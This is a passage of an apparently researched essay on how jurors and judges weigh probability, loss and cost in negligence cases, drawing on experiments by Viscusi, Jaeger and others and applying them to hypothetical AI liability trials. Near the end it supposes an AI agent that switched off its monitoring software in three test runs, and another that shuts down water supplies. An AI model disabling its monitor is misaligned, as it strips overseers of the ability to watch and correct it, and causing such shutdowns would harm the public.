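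Viscusi surveyed almost 100 judges for *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* (1999) and found that they too had the usual biases in their beliefs about risk. Most of these biases did not carry over into their legal decisions. The exceptions were ambiguity aversion, hindsight bias, and a tendency to misread negligence rules.

### Where jurors misapplied the negligence rule

In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi (2001) gave a series of accident cases to almost 500 citizens eligible for jury service. They did not apply the negligence rules properly, and their errors were greatest when a large loss had a low probability. Judges had more accurate beliefs about risk and were less drawn to what Viscusi calls the zero-risk mentality, the view that any remaining risk is unacceptable. That mentality would push verdicts towards liability, because jurors who hold it could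 fault a company for any risk it left in place.

In the 1999 survey, judges avoided many of the mistakes that jurors make, but they still made systematic errors. Both groups' errors were concentrated in cases of small probability and large loss, which is the kind of case a catastrophic AI risk would present.

An error here means a departure from the Hand formula, so a juror could err by misjudging the probability or by caring about something the formula leaves out. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary probability, loss and cost independently and tell jurors all three.

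### Jaeger's experiments

In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, Jaeger (2025) reported five experiments with 1,046 American adults recruited online. Each participant read one short negligence case in which a harm had already happened and a precaution would have prevented it. The case gave the cost of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the expected loss (L), then repeated all three in bold. Participants rated from 1 to 8 how strongly they agreed that the defendant had been negligent.

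In three of the experiments, a farmer named Dylan chose a cheaper method of farming that might cause a landslide and destroy a neighbour's barn. In the other two, the owner of a cricket field did not put up safety netting, and a ball injured someone in the park next door.

Jaeger chose the numbers so that the low precaution cost was always below P × L and the high cost was always above it. Under the Hand formula, verdicts should therefore have depended only on whether the cost was low or high, not on changes in P or L.

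| Experiment | Participants | B (low / high) | P (low / high) | L (low / high) | Average rating, low P to high P | Average rating, high B to low B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Landslide | 214 | $6 / $100,000 | 0.2% / 20% | $4,000 / $400,000 | 4.67 to 5.63 | 4.35 to 5.95 |
| 2. Cricket, individual owner | 199 | $4 / $14,400 | 1% / 40% | $600 / $24,000 | 6.35 to 6.82 | 6.17 to 7.00 |
| 3. Cricket, company owner | 209 | $4 / $14,400 | 1% / 40% | $600 / $24,000 | 6.47 to 7.16 | no clear difference |
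| 4. Landslide, new figures | 215 | $90 / $9,000 | 0.6% / 60% | not varied separately | 4.41 to 5.82 | 4.72 to 5.51 |
| 5. Landslide, sums done for participants | 209 | $90 / $9,000 | 0.6% / 60% | not varied separately | 5.13 to 6.07 | 4.95 to 6.26 |

A higher probability raised the ratings in all five experiments and a cheaper precaution raised them in four, so participants gave some weight to costs and benefits. The size of the loss mattered in only one of the three experiments that varied it separately, the cricket case with an individual owner.

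The contrast between probability and loss is clearest in the first experiment. Raising the probability by a factor of 100 added 0.96 points to the average rating, while raising the loss by the same factor added 0.02.

The comparison between probability and cost is much less clear. Cost had the larger effect in three of the five experiments. In the first three, cost varied far more than probability, so in the fourth Jaeger varied each by a factor of 100. Probability then had the larger effect, but the gap was small enough to be chance. In the fifth experiment cost was slightly ahead again. Probability was the most consistent influence, and a stronger one than the formula allows, but these results don't establish that it outweighs cost.

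Participants had little idea what had influenced them. In the first three experiments, they reported that cost, probability and loss had mattered about equally, even though loss had no detectable effect in two of those experiments. Lawyers who interview jurors after a verdict should probably be cautious about jurors' explanations of their decisions.

### Is the weight on probability a moral judgment?

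Jaeger explains the results through a theory of negligence derived from Immanuel Kant. On this view, people are free and equal, and nobody may use another person merely as a means to their own ends. Someone who exposes a neighbour to a significant risk without consent, for private gain, uses the neighbour in this way. The cost of avoiding the risk is then irrelevant or, in softer versions of the theory, secondary.

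Kantians can measure the significance of a risk broadly, by both its probability and its severity, or narrowly, mainly by its probability as long as the harm is more than trivial. On the narrow version, if I act knowing that I am 99% certain to hurt you, I have used you for my purposes whether you end up bruised or dead. An English case about a cricket ball, *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), offers some support for this version. Lord Oaksey wrote in that case that a careful person guards against risks that are "reasonably likely to happen". Jaeger's results fit the narrow version best.

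The fifth experiment tested whether participants relied on the probability only because they wanted to compare costs and benefits but were reluctant to do the multiplication. The text told them which farming method cost-benefit analysis favoured. The probability still affected their ratings, so a dislike of arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

It is harder to rule out the objection that cost-benefit thinking can come in degrees. When the safer method cost $9,000 and the chance of a landslide was 60%, it would have saved an expected $6,000, so rejecting it was fairly close to negligent. With a 0.6% chance, it would have saved only $135. A juror who considered how far the cost exceeded the expected savings would blame Dylan less in the second situation, even without any Kantian reasoning. Jaeger found much the same pattern after converting the ratings into verdicts of negligent or not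 negligent, but jurors who are unsure where negligence begins would also produce that pattern.

The weak effect of the size of the loss is better evidence against jurors using the Hand formula. Making the barn 100 times more valuable raises the expected benefit of the precaution exactly as much as making the landslide 100 times more likely. A juror who weighs how far the benefit exceeds the cost should respond to both changes, but participants in the first experiment responded only to the probability.

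The railroad experiment had produced a similar result. Multiplying the loss by 100 left lay verdicts almost unchanged. The judges in that study, however, did take probability into account. For each judge, Hastie and Viscusi divided the expected loss by the cost of the repair. The loss and the cost were the same for all the judges, so this ratio depended only on how likely each judge thought the accident was. A ratio of 3.6 corresponds to a probability of about 35%. Among judges who knew of the accident, none with a ratio of 3.6 or lower would have awarded punitive damages, while about half of those with higher ratios would have.

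Cost, probability and loss together never explained more than 21% of the variation in Jaeger's ratings. In the second experiment, 69% of participants found the owner negligent for not spending $14,400 to remove a 1% chance of a $600 injury, an expected loss of $6. Neither the economic nor the Kantian theory supports that verdict. Jaeger suggests that participants may have blamed the owner for knowing about the risk, or may have been applying strict liability without realising it. The zero-risk premium is another possible explanation, because the precaution in every case would have eliminated the risk.

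### Two risks with the same expected loss

Suppose two AI developers each leave out a safeguard. One thereby creates a 10% chance of losing other people $10 million. The other creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing them $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases:

0.1 × $10 million = $1 million

0.00001 × $100 billion = $1 million.

If the safeguard would have removed the risk completely, the Hand formula gives the same result for the two developers. They were negligent if the safeguard cost $800,000, but not if it cost $1.2 million.

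A juror who ignored probability altogether would compare the cost of the safeguard with the full loss, and so would expect the first developer to spend up to $10 million and the second up to $100 billion. Both standards are too strict, but the one for the remote catastrophe is too strict by a factor of 100,000.

Prospect theory predicts a milder version of the same error. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, a 10% chance counts as about 17%, and a 1-in-100,000 chance counts as about 1 in 2,800. The likely loss would then feel like an expected $1.7 million and the remote one like $35 million. The theory also assumes that each extra dollar lost hurts slightly less than the last, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The 1-in-100,000 figure extrapolates far beyond the data, though, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to gambles with probabilities of 1% or more. They had warned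 in 1979 that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them. A juror who rounded 1 in 100,000 down to zero would excuse the second developer even if the safeguard had cost almost nothing.

Jaeger's main result suggests the opposite of probability neglect. If probability matters and the size of the loss hardly does, jurors should judge the first developer more harshly.

| Approach | 10% chance of $10 million | 1-in-100,000 chance of $100 billion | Who looks worse? |
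|---|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | worth up to $1 million to prevent | worth up to $1 million to prevent | neither |
| Complete probability neglect | worth up to $10 million | worth up to $100 billion | second developer |
| Overweighting, on the 1992 curve | feels like $1.7 million | feels like $35 million | second developer |
| Rounding tiny risks to zero | worth preventing | not worth preventing | first developer |
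| Jaeger's main result | higher rating for negligence | lower rating | first developer |

Jaeger's first two experiments contain this comparison on a smaller scale. In the landslide case, a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn and a 0.2% chance of losing a $400,000 barn both have an expected loss of $800. His published averages imply that participants gave negligence ratings 0.94 points higher for the more likely, cheaper loss, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance.

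In the cricket case with an individual owner, a 40% chance of a $600 injury and a 1% chance of a $24,000 injury both have an expected loss of $240. Going by the averages, the unlikely, more serious injury scored 0.28 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the preference for blaming the likelier harm did not appear when the harm was a physical injury, even though nobody's life was at risk. This is a reason not to extend the landslide result to a disaster that could kill people.

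### Can both sets of findings be right?

Viscusi's and Jaeger's findings are compatible to some extent, because probability can affect verdicts even if jurors don't discount small probabilities enough. In the landslide experiment, raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% moved the average rating by less than one point out of eight. In the low-risk version, 55% of participants still called Dylan negligent, averaging over the cheap and expensive precautions. An eight-point scale can't show a hundredfold difference, so the small change in ratings doesn't prove much by itself. But the results are consistent with jurors starting out strongly inclined to blame and blaming somewhat more as the probability rises. Viscusi would count many of these jurors' verdicts in low-risk cases as errors, while Jaeger would still find that probability had an effect.

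This doesn't explain why the size of the loss should dominate in Sunstein's account and barely matter in Jaeger's. One possible reason is emotion. Jaeger described losses in dollars and left out deaths because he expected people to resist putting a price on them. If Rottenstreich and Hsee were right, people should pay attention to probability when outcomes are this bland. Researchers have tested this explanation, but outside the courtroom, where Sunstein's arsenic survey supports it for household spending and the large replication of the kiss experiment counts against it. Jaeger suggests adding a risk of death to his cases to see whether severity then gains the extra influence that probability has.

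Another possibility is that Jaeger's participants used the probability because it was printed in front of them twice. Real jurors usually have to work out a probability from conflicting testimony, so Jaeger accepts that his studies may overstate its influence. They might overstate the influence of the loss too, but an older experiment that he reviews suggests otherwise. In 1988 Marylie Karlovac and John Darley told 236 students about a man who parked a heavy construction buggy on a slope. They varied the damage expected if it rolled away, but didn't put that damage and the cost of preventing it on a common scale. Greater expected damage generally led to higher ratings of negligence, at least when the man had taken few or moderate precautions. Perhaps people can picture a runaway buggy hitting something valuable more easily than they can feel the difference between $4,000 and $400,000. This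 is a guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Jaeger's fifth experiment tested only whether doing the arithmetic for people removes the effect of probability, and it doesn't.

The size of the probability may also matter. In an older study of choices between gambles, Kahneman and Tversky offered people a 45% chance of losing 6,000 or a 90% chance of losing 3,000, and 92% preferred the 45% chance. Jaeger cites this aversion to the likelier loss as another possible reason why probability outweighed loss in his experiments. But when Kahneman and Tversky changed the chances to 0.1% and 0.2%, keeping the ratio the same, 70% chose the smaller loss, so people cared more about the size of the loss when both losses were unlikely.

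If jurors behave like those gamblers, Jaeger's result could reverse for very small risks. The lowest probability in his cases was 0.2%, 200 times the risk the second developer created. This explanation is the most promising because the same kind of choice produced both patterns in the same research. No one has yet tested it on negligence verdicts, and choosing a gamble for oneself is different from judging someone who imposed a risk on others.

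In all of Jaeger's cases, the harm had already happened. After an accident, a low probability works as an excuse because it suggests that the defendant was unlucky. Before an accident, it can only offer reassurance, which frightened people may not accept. None of Jaeger's participants judged a risk before harm occurred, so his experiments can't show whether probability would still influence people when a catastrophe is only threatened. The railroad experiment did include a group that judged the risk beforehand, but it left participants to estimate the probability themselves.

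Jaeger mentions that before physicists began work at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If the loss L is infinite, P × L is infinite for any probability P above zero, and under the Hand formula the physicists would have to take every available precaution, including never switching the machine on. A jury that ignored the probability would reach the same answer. To allow the experiment, jurors would have to either put a finite value on the Earth or decide that some probabilities are too small to count.

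## Do vivid evidence and the wording of a risk change verdicts?

Jaeger described losses in dollars and printed each probability in bold. In a real trial, lawyers and experts also choose how to show the harm and, separately, how to phrase the risk. A photograph of a burned hand makes an injury easier to picture, but it doesn't show how often the product burns people. An expert can restate a 0.1% risk as "1 in 1,000" without showing jurors an injury.

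*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* defines information as vivid if it is emotionally interesting, easy to picture, and close to the observer in time, space or sensory detail. An injured plaintiff sitting in the courtroom fits this definition well. In the escalator case that Hastie and Viscusi quote, Judge Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger appears as "a person, not a probability".

### Photographs of injuries

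Most research on vivid evidence concerns gruesome photographs in murder trials. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (2006), Bright and Goodman-Delahunty gave 102 Australian students a written summary of a murder case. Some also saw photographs of the victim's wounds, others saw neutral photographs of the crime scene, and the rest saw none. The conviction rates were 41.2% with gruesome photographs, 38.2% with neutral ones and 8.8% with none, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *The Grim Power of Grim Evidence* (2007).

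If the groups were equal in size, those figures mean 14, 13 and 3 people out of 34. People who saw pictures of any kind voted to convict far more often than those who saw none, but gruesome pictures added only one vote. Gruesome detail in the written testimony had no effect on convictions.

The comparison group matters in the wider literature too. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) summarises a 2018 meta-analysis of such experiments by Rebecca Grady and colleagues. Gruesome photographs made guilty verdicts slightly more common than neutral photographs did, and the difference was larger when the comparison group saw no images. The comparison with neutral photographs gives the better estimate of what gore adds, because a comparison with no images also includes whatever effect ordinary pictures have.

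Guilt is a question for criminal juries. In a civil case, a photograph may properly influence damages because it can show how much pain an injury caused. Influence on liability is harder to justify when nobody disputes the injury. Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, found only three earlier experiments on civil cases, all with students:

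- Photographs of a girl with a bleeding head wound, hit by a car, led to more findings of liability.
- Photographs of a boy's badly injured leg raised damages. The increase came mainly when the photographs were in colour, the injury was severe and the building's owner seemed responsible, according to Georgia True in the Northumbria Student Academic Journal.
- Photographs of an injured hand didn't change ratings of the defendant's negligence, but they made participants more willing to award damages.

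In *The Impact of Graphic Injury Photographs on Liability Verdicts* (The Jury Expert, 2009), the trial consultant Bryan Edelman tested a product liability case in which steam from a vaporizer had burned a baby's hands. Edelman wrote the case to lean slightly towards the manufacturer. Without injury photographs, 42% of participants found for the baby, compared with 51% when they saw photographs taken within hours of the accident. When the defence added pictures of the hands after successful skin grafts, the figure fell to 40%. The early photographs also raised the median award for pain and suffering, and the defence's pictures did not bring it back down.

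Edelman called the effect on liability improper. Another consultant replied that the photographs show the harm the manufacturer should have foreseen and designed against. That is a fair point, since the expected loss is part of the Hand formula. But participants in every group had already read about the third-degree burns, so the photographs could help only if participants hadn't understood from the text how serious such burns are.

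Salerno and Phalen's own experiment makes the effect on verdicts look less dependable. They recruited 223 people online to judge a real case, with the company's name changed, in which part of a highway guardrail had cut off a driver's leg. They analysed the answers of the 211 who passed attention checks. Everyone read a description of the injury, which both sides agreed about, and some also saw a photograph of the severed leg. The photograph had no significant effect on liability verdicts. Average awards were lower among those who saw it ($6.0 million against $7.1 million), though this could be chance.

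The photograph did make participants feel more disgusted. Those who felt more disgusted agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence and less with the company's, even on matters unrelated to the injury, such as whether the company knew that a part was unsafe. Salerno and Phalen argue that disgust biased how participants read the evidence. This is plausible, but they list the verdict question before the ratings of evidence and emotion, so some participants may have decided against the company and then given ratings to match.

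They also noticed that the two earlier civil experiments with the clearest effects had shown children with their whole bodies in view. Edelman's experiment, which they didn't count, fits this pattern only partly, because it involved a child but the photographs showed only the hands. The victim's race or ethnicity may also matter. Phalen, Salerno and colleagues (2023), in *White Mock Jurors' Moral Emotional Responses to Viewing Female Victim Photographs*, showed a murder trial video to 1,261 white participants. Photographs of the body increased guilty verdicts through emotions such as anger and disgust when the victim was white or Latina, but not when she was Black.

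Disgust has the best support of any emotion as an explanation for why gruesome evidence affects guilt decisions. Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments on these decisions. Disgust helped to explain the effect in three of the six that measured it, and those three were among the better studies. Five of the six that measured fear found no such role for it. This limits how well the research applies to catastrophic risk, because the prospect of a disaster is more likely to frighten jurors than to disgust them.

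### Animations, and the case against a general vividness effect

A computer-animated reconstruction of an accident could change how likely the accident seems. Neal Roese and colleagues tested this in 2006 with traffic accidents. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports that hindsight bias was more than twice as large when people watched an animation as when they had a text and a diagram. The comparison concerns judgments of likelihood, not verdicts, and the increase could be small if the bias was already small with the text and diagram.

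Roese and colleagues also found that when the animation stopped just before the collision, viewers rated a crash as more likely than did people who had seen it occur, and called this the propensity effect. Seeing vehicles close in on each other seems to make the crash feel inevitable. An animation can therefore inflate viewers' estimates of a crash's probability even when they don't know the outcome, which matters for accidents that have not happened.

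Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory research in 1982 and found little evidence that vivid information influences judgment more than dull information with the same content. The clearest exception was that individual case histories tended to outweigh statistics, but this may have more to do with people neglecting statistics than with vividness.

In some later courtroom experiments, vivid evidence also failed to change verdicts. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of research on brain scans, describes one in which an expert testified that the defendant had brain damage and showed an image with the damage highlighted. The testimony and image changed neither verdicts nor sentences. Vivid displays can, however, help jurors understand a case. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues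 (2019) gave 91 people photographs, 3D visualisations or a 3D-printed model in a mock trial, and found that 3D imaging helped them understand technical language.

These results are consistent with each other if the content of an image matters more than its vividness. A photograph of a wound can disgust people and an animation of a crash can make its cause look obvious, but a brain scan may do neither. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing all three in one case.

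### The same probability in different words

In *Thinking about low-probability events*, Koehler and Macchi (2004) propose that an unlikely event carries more weight when people can easily think of examples of it, an idea called exemplar cueing. They tested it with DNA evidence in two experiments, in which mock jurors read about a murder and a suspect whose DNA matched a sample from the crime. The suspect said the match was a coincidence.

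Suppose that one unrelated person in 1,000 would match the sample. An expert could say that the suspect had a 0.1% chance of matching by coincidence, which directs attention to him alone and brings no other possible matches to mind. If the expert instead said that 1 in 1,000 people in a city of a million would match, jurors could imagine about 1,000 other people who might have left the sample. In a village of 500, the same rate implies an average of half a person, so the theory predicts that mentioning the village would help the suspect much less.

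Koehler and Macchi found that mock jurors took the claim that a match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Some of the wording changes that swayed them had no logical bearing on the case.

The size of the group can have a logical bearing, though. If the DNA is the only evidence and any of N other people could have left the sample, the probability that it came from the suspect is

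1 / (1 + N × 0.001).

With a million other possible sources, the probability that the suspect is the source is about 0.1%. If other evidence has narrowed those million to 10, it is about 99%. A juror who hears "0.1% chance of a coincidence" may wrongly conclude that there is a 99.9% chance that the suspect is the source, whatever the other evidence. Wording that brings other people to mind could therefore correct an error, but it could also mislead jurors if the other evidence has already ruled most of those people out.

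The difference can be large. In another of Koehler's experiments, reported by Times Higher Education, 56% of mock jurors thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source when the statistics were percentages about that defendant, compared with 10% when they were frequencies that drew attention to other people. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain because the news report pairs 0.01% with one in a billion, which don't match, probably because of a misprint.

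Frequency wording alone may explain the effect that Koehler and Macchi attribute to exemplar cueing. Newell, Mitchell and Hayes, in *Getting scarred and winning lotteries* (2007), varied the wording of risks such as being scarred by laser surgery. They found strong support for the simpler idea that any frequency, such as "20 out of 2,000", makes an outcome easier to imagine than a percentage does, and only limited support for exemplar cueing. The result is disputed because some of their conditions may not have met the theory's requirements for bringing examples to mind. Both explanations predict that "1 in 1,000 people in a city of a million" will have more impact than "0.1%", but they differ on whether the size of the city matters.

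Wording can also change professionals' decisions. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient, "Mr. Jones". When they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused to discharge him. When they read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit one, 41% refused. The frequency seems to have made them picture the violent patients. A 20% risk isn't remote, so the effect isn't limited to tiny probabilities. The experiment doesn't show which wording led to better decisions.

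### What an AI trial might show a jury

No one has tested these effects with evidence about AI, so we can only infer them from research on murder trials, injury claims and psychiatric assessments. Three kinds of AI evidence seem likely to produce them.

Suppose a developer tested an AI agent 10,000 times before release, and in three runs it switched off the software monitoring it. The plaintiff shows the jury one of the three transcripts. The transcript is directly relevant to liability, unlike the photograph of the severed leg, because it can prove what the developer knew. But it doesn't show the other 9,997 runs, and people tend to give case histories more weight than statistics.

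Gruesome written detail made no difference in Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, so the photograph research is a poor guide to how much a transcript would move jurors. Showing all three transcripts might have little more emotional effect than showing one, since Bean (2020), in *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions*, found that four different photographs of a murder victim had no more effect than one shown for the same total time.

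The developer would probably describe the result as a 0.03% failure rate. The plaintiff could say that, at this rate, an agent carrying out ten million tasks a month would switch off its monitor 3,000 times. The second version leads jurors to picture far more failures, but it also assumes that the test resembled ordinary use. If the testers had designed the task to provoke misbehaviour, 3,000 would be far too high. The jury would need to know how the test worked before using either number.

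A film or animation might show an AI agent shutting down water supplies across the country. The propensity effect suggests that it could make the failure look inevitable, particularly if it ended just before the pumps stopped. However, vehicle crashes involve visible motion, and a chain of software failures may not create the same sense of inevitability.

Detail could also mislead jurors by making a disaster seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. Adding steps makes a scenario easier to follow, but each uncertain step makes it less probable. If the national shutdown requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened,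 the whole sequence has about a 3% chance. The total risk of a shutdown might be higher because there could be other routes to it, but the film would show only one.

Suppose an expert puts the yearly chance of a stoppage at any one water utility between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and 20,000 utilities run the software. The expected number of stoppages is then between 0.02 and 2 a year. Jurors can imagine actual towns losing their water at the top of the range, but at the bottom there will usually be none to imagine. If exemplar cueing applies, the top figure may influence jurors more than the expert intended. Stating the range as 0.0001% to 0.01% would probably make both figures less influential.

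A simultaneous national failure has no such group to count. An expert can call it a 1-in-10,000 risk per year, but jurors can't picture 10,000 versions of the same country with the pumps failing in one. On Koehler and Macchi's theory, the number alone may have little effect on them. The dramatised scenario could give them an example to picture, so a plaintiff has a reason to show it and a developer has a reason to object.

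## Do jurors punish a company for having calculated the risk?

Before it sells a product, a company may estimate how many people the product will hurt, what a safer design would cost and whether the improvement is worth the money. These estimates may be some of the most damaging numbers in a trial. But this is the comparison in the Hand formula, so a company that makes it honestly and follows the result should not be negligent, and certainly not reckless. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors would agree or see such a company as cold-blooded.

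### The car with the dangerous wiring

Viscusi gave each of 489 jury-eligible people one version of a case about a car whose electrical system had caused fatal burns. In most versions, a safer design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. The company had not adopted it. Everyone read that courts had awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensatory damages, and that the company had since changed the design. US courts usually keep evidence of such later changes from jurors deciding whether a defendant was at fault, so this detail may have raised blame in every version. Participants then read standard instructions on punitive damages and said whether they would award any, and how much.

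The versions differed in how the company had reached its decision. In one, it had done no analysis and thought the risk was probably not significant. In another, it had weighed the cost against the expected deaths, counting each death as an $800,000 loss, the amount the courts had awarded. In a third, it had counted each death as $3 million, the figure the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, used when it wrote its own rules.

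Economists call the agency's figure the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, or accept for small increases. If 10,000 workers each earn an extra $910 a year for taking a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the group receives $9.1 million for the one death expected among them. Compensation awards are much lower because they mainly replace the dead person's income.

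*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the results and those of a follow-up that tested two more versions on 206 people.

| What the company did | Would award punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| No analysis, and the safer design cost only $1 million per life saved | 92% | $1 million |
| Analysis, with each life at $800,000 | no change from no analysis | $3.5 million |
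| Analysis, with each life at $3 million | no reduction | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: analysis, with an explanation of its benefits | 76% | $1 million |

Participants were no less willing to punish the company when it had analysed the risk, and the median award rose. The median rose again when the company used the government's higher figure, even though doing so showed more concern for safety and followed official practice. Viscusi thinks the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it, and that jurors who wanted the company to care more about safety would name a sum above the company's own figure.

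Anchoring can't explain the whole pattern. Participants in every version had already seen the $800,000 figure, so the company that used it in its analysis gave them no new number. Yet the median award against that company was $3.5 million, compared with $1 million when there was no analysis.

Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, gives reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The difference in awards between companies that did and did not analyse the risk was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The geometric mean, an average that limits the influence of very large awards, was only one and a half times higher with an analysis than without one. The tenfold rise in the median probably exaggerates the effect, because a median can jump when a few people switch from one round number to another, such as from $1 million to $10 million.

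The evidence is also mixed on whether risk analyses make punitive awards more frequent. The abstract of Viscusi's working paper reports that they do, but the 2015 account reports no change. With 85% already in favour of punitive awards, there was little room for an increase. The firmest result is that doing an analysis did not protect the company.

The company's claim to protection is less clear than the experiment assumes. At $3 million a life, preventing ten deaths was worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the safer design. But Viscusi reports that economists' estimates at about that time were around $7 million a life, which would make the safer design worth $70 million. By that figure, the company failed the Hand test, and participants who thought it had priced life too low were right. It would still be hard to call a company reckless for using the government's $3 million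 figure. Feigenson suggests a clearer test, in which the safer design costs something like $100 million for each life saved.

People were most lenient when the company explained its decision. In that version, similar studies had led the company to strengthen the doors and add stability controls. It had rejected the new electrical design because the cost to consumers was too high, and had chosen other changes that "might save more lives at less cost". In this group, 76% favoured punitive damages, compared with 89% when the company had ignored its engineer's analysis. With about 100 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The explanation may have persuaded people that such studies are useful, or they may have liked the company's better safety record.

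A real defendant could spend hours on that explanation. Vidmar (2004) complained in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* that many of the experiments in the book that reprints this one used very short case summaries that favored the plaintiff. The 85% figure does not predict what happens in court. Feigenson cites a study of 74 counties in which juries awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won, though many of those cases would have given jurors no grounds for punishment.

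### The Pinto, the Malibu and the minivan

Viscusi began with real verdicts. In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a freeway, and the crash and fire killed the driver and seriously injured 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the courts later cut to $3.5 million. The case became famous for a calculation in which Ford estimated that a fuel system change would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million in total, and bring benefits of $49.6 million. Ford had valued each burn death at $200,000.

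Ford prepared its Pinto calculation because it expected a new federal safety rule, according to Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The calculation concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions like the one that injured Grimshaw. Its $137.5 million cost estimate covered $11 changes to 12.5 million vehicles, far more than the number of Pintos. The document therefore doesn't record a decision about the danger in Grimshaw's case, contrary to the popular story that Ford found it cheaper to let Pinto owners burn than to fix the car. This makes the verdict weak evidence that jurors punish companies for calculating the risk.

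The General Motors case is closer to the experiment. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people severely burned when a speeding drunk driver hit their 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later reduced this to about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo in which a company engineer, Edward Ivey, also valued each death at $200,000. On that basis, preventing every fuel-fed fire was worth about $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said moving the tank would have cost $8.59. Ivey had added that a human death "is really beyond value", but a juror told reporters afterwards, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

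Viscusi argues that GM's mistake was valuing each life too low. At $7 million a life, the benefit of moving the tank rises from $2.20 to $77 a car, well above the cost of $8.59. But the $7 million is in 2000 dollars, and GM's memo dates from 1973, when prices were about a quarter as high. Correcting for inflation reduces the benefit to about $20, which is still more than the cost. So the jury had grounds to find GM negligent, though that doesn't justify an award of $4.8 billion.

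In *Jimenez v. Chrysler*, the jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages over the death of six-year-old Sergio Jimenez. He was riding unbuckled in a Dodge Caravan when his mother ran a red light and another car hit them. The van rolled over, the rear door opened and he was thrown out. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents a vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi reports that Chrysler saw no significant risk in the existing latch. A federal appeals court overturned the award in 2001.

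The Jimenez family's lawyers accused Chrysler of comparing the publicity and lost sales that would follow from admitting the defect with the cost of fighting wrongful death suits. Unlike the Hand formula, this calculation counts only the company's own losses. Jurors who approve of weighing safety against cost could still reasonably punish a company for it.

Viscusi's cases are also one-sided. Most are very large verdicts against companies that had studied a risk and did nothing about it. A company whose study led it to fix the problem may never have been sued.

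### Is it hindsight, or a moral objection?

Viscusi attributed much of the hostility to hindsight. After an accident, jurors see a person who died and a repair that would have cost 50 cents or $11. They overlook that the company would have had to repair every car without knowing who would be hurt.

MacCoun agreed in his reply that this comparison would be misleading and unfair to the company, but said it was not hindsight bias as psychologists use the term. All of Viscusi's participants knew about the deaths, so their judgments couldn't be compared with those of people who didn't. Viscusi also had no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. Knowing the outcome may help explain why 85% wanted to punish a company that had done no analysis, but it can't by itself explain why awards differed between the versions.

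MacCoun offered another interpretation, that the values built into risk analysis conflict with ordinary ideas of justice and blame. Someone who thinks it wrong to trade a life for money will blame a company more for making the trade deliberately. According to Feigenson, Viscusi has also conceded that jurors may see such trades as taboo.

The wording of the experiment suggests a third explanation. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was probably not significant, while the one that did had counted expected deaths. Punitive damages usually depend on whether the defendant knew of a grave danger, so participants who punished the second company more may have been following their instructions. Jurors in a Georgia case over the fuel tanks on GM pickup trucks kept repeating "they knew" in interviews about their $101 million punitive award.

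A new experiment could separate these explanations:

- Some participants would judge the company before anyone had died. If hindsight causes the hostility to risk analysis, it should fade in this group. If people object to pricing lives, it should remain.
- In another version, the company would predict ten deaths without putting a price on them. If awards rose anyway, jurors would be punishing knowledge of the danger.
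- The company could also reject the repair because the same $40 million would save twenty lives elsewhere. People who object to trading lives for money should mind this much less.

Viscusi's follow-up came close to the last of these, and awards fell, but the company in that version also had a better safety record.

Repeating the experiment with a product other than a car would help. Feigenson suspects that a car company, burn deaths and a cost-benefit analysis reminded participants of the Pinto, and that they were in effect punishing Ford. If so, jurors might be less hostile to a company in an industry with no such story. For now, the moral objection and the company's knowledge both seem more likely than hindsight to explain the differences between the versions, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

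### AI risk reports as trial evidence

AI developers now write about much larger harms than Ford or GM did. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes its use of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It also describes reviewing each model before staff can use it and again before release. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that it understated how much the company's AI progress had sped up.

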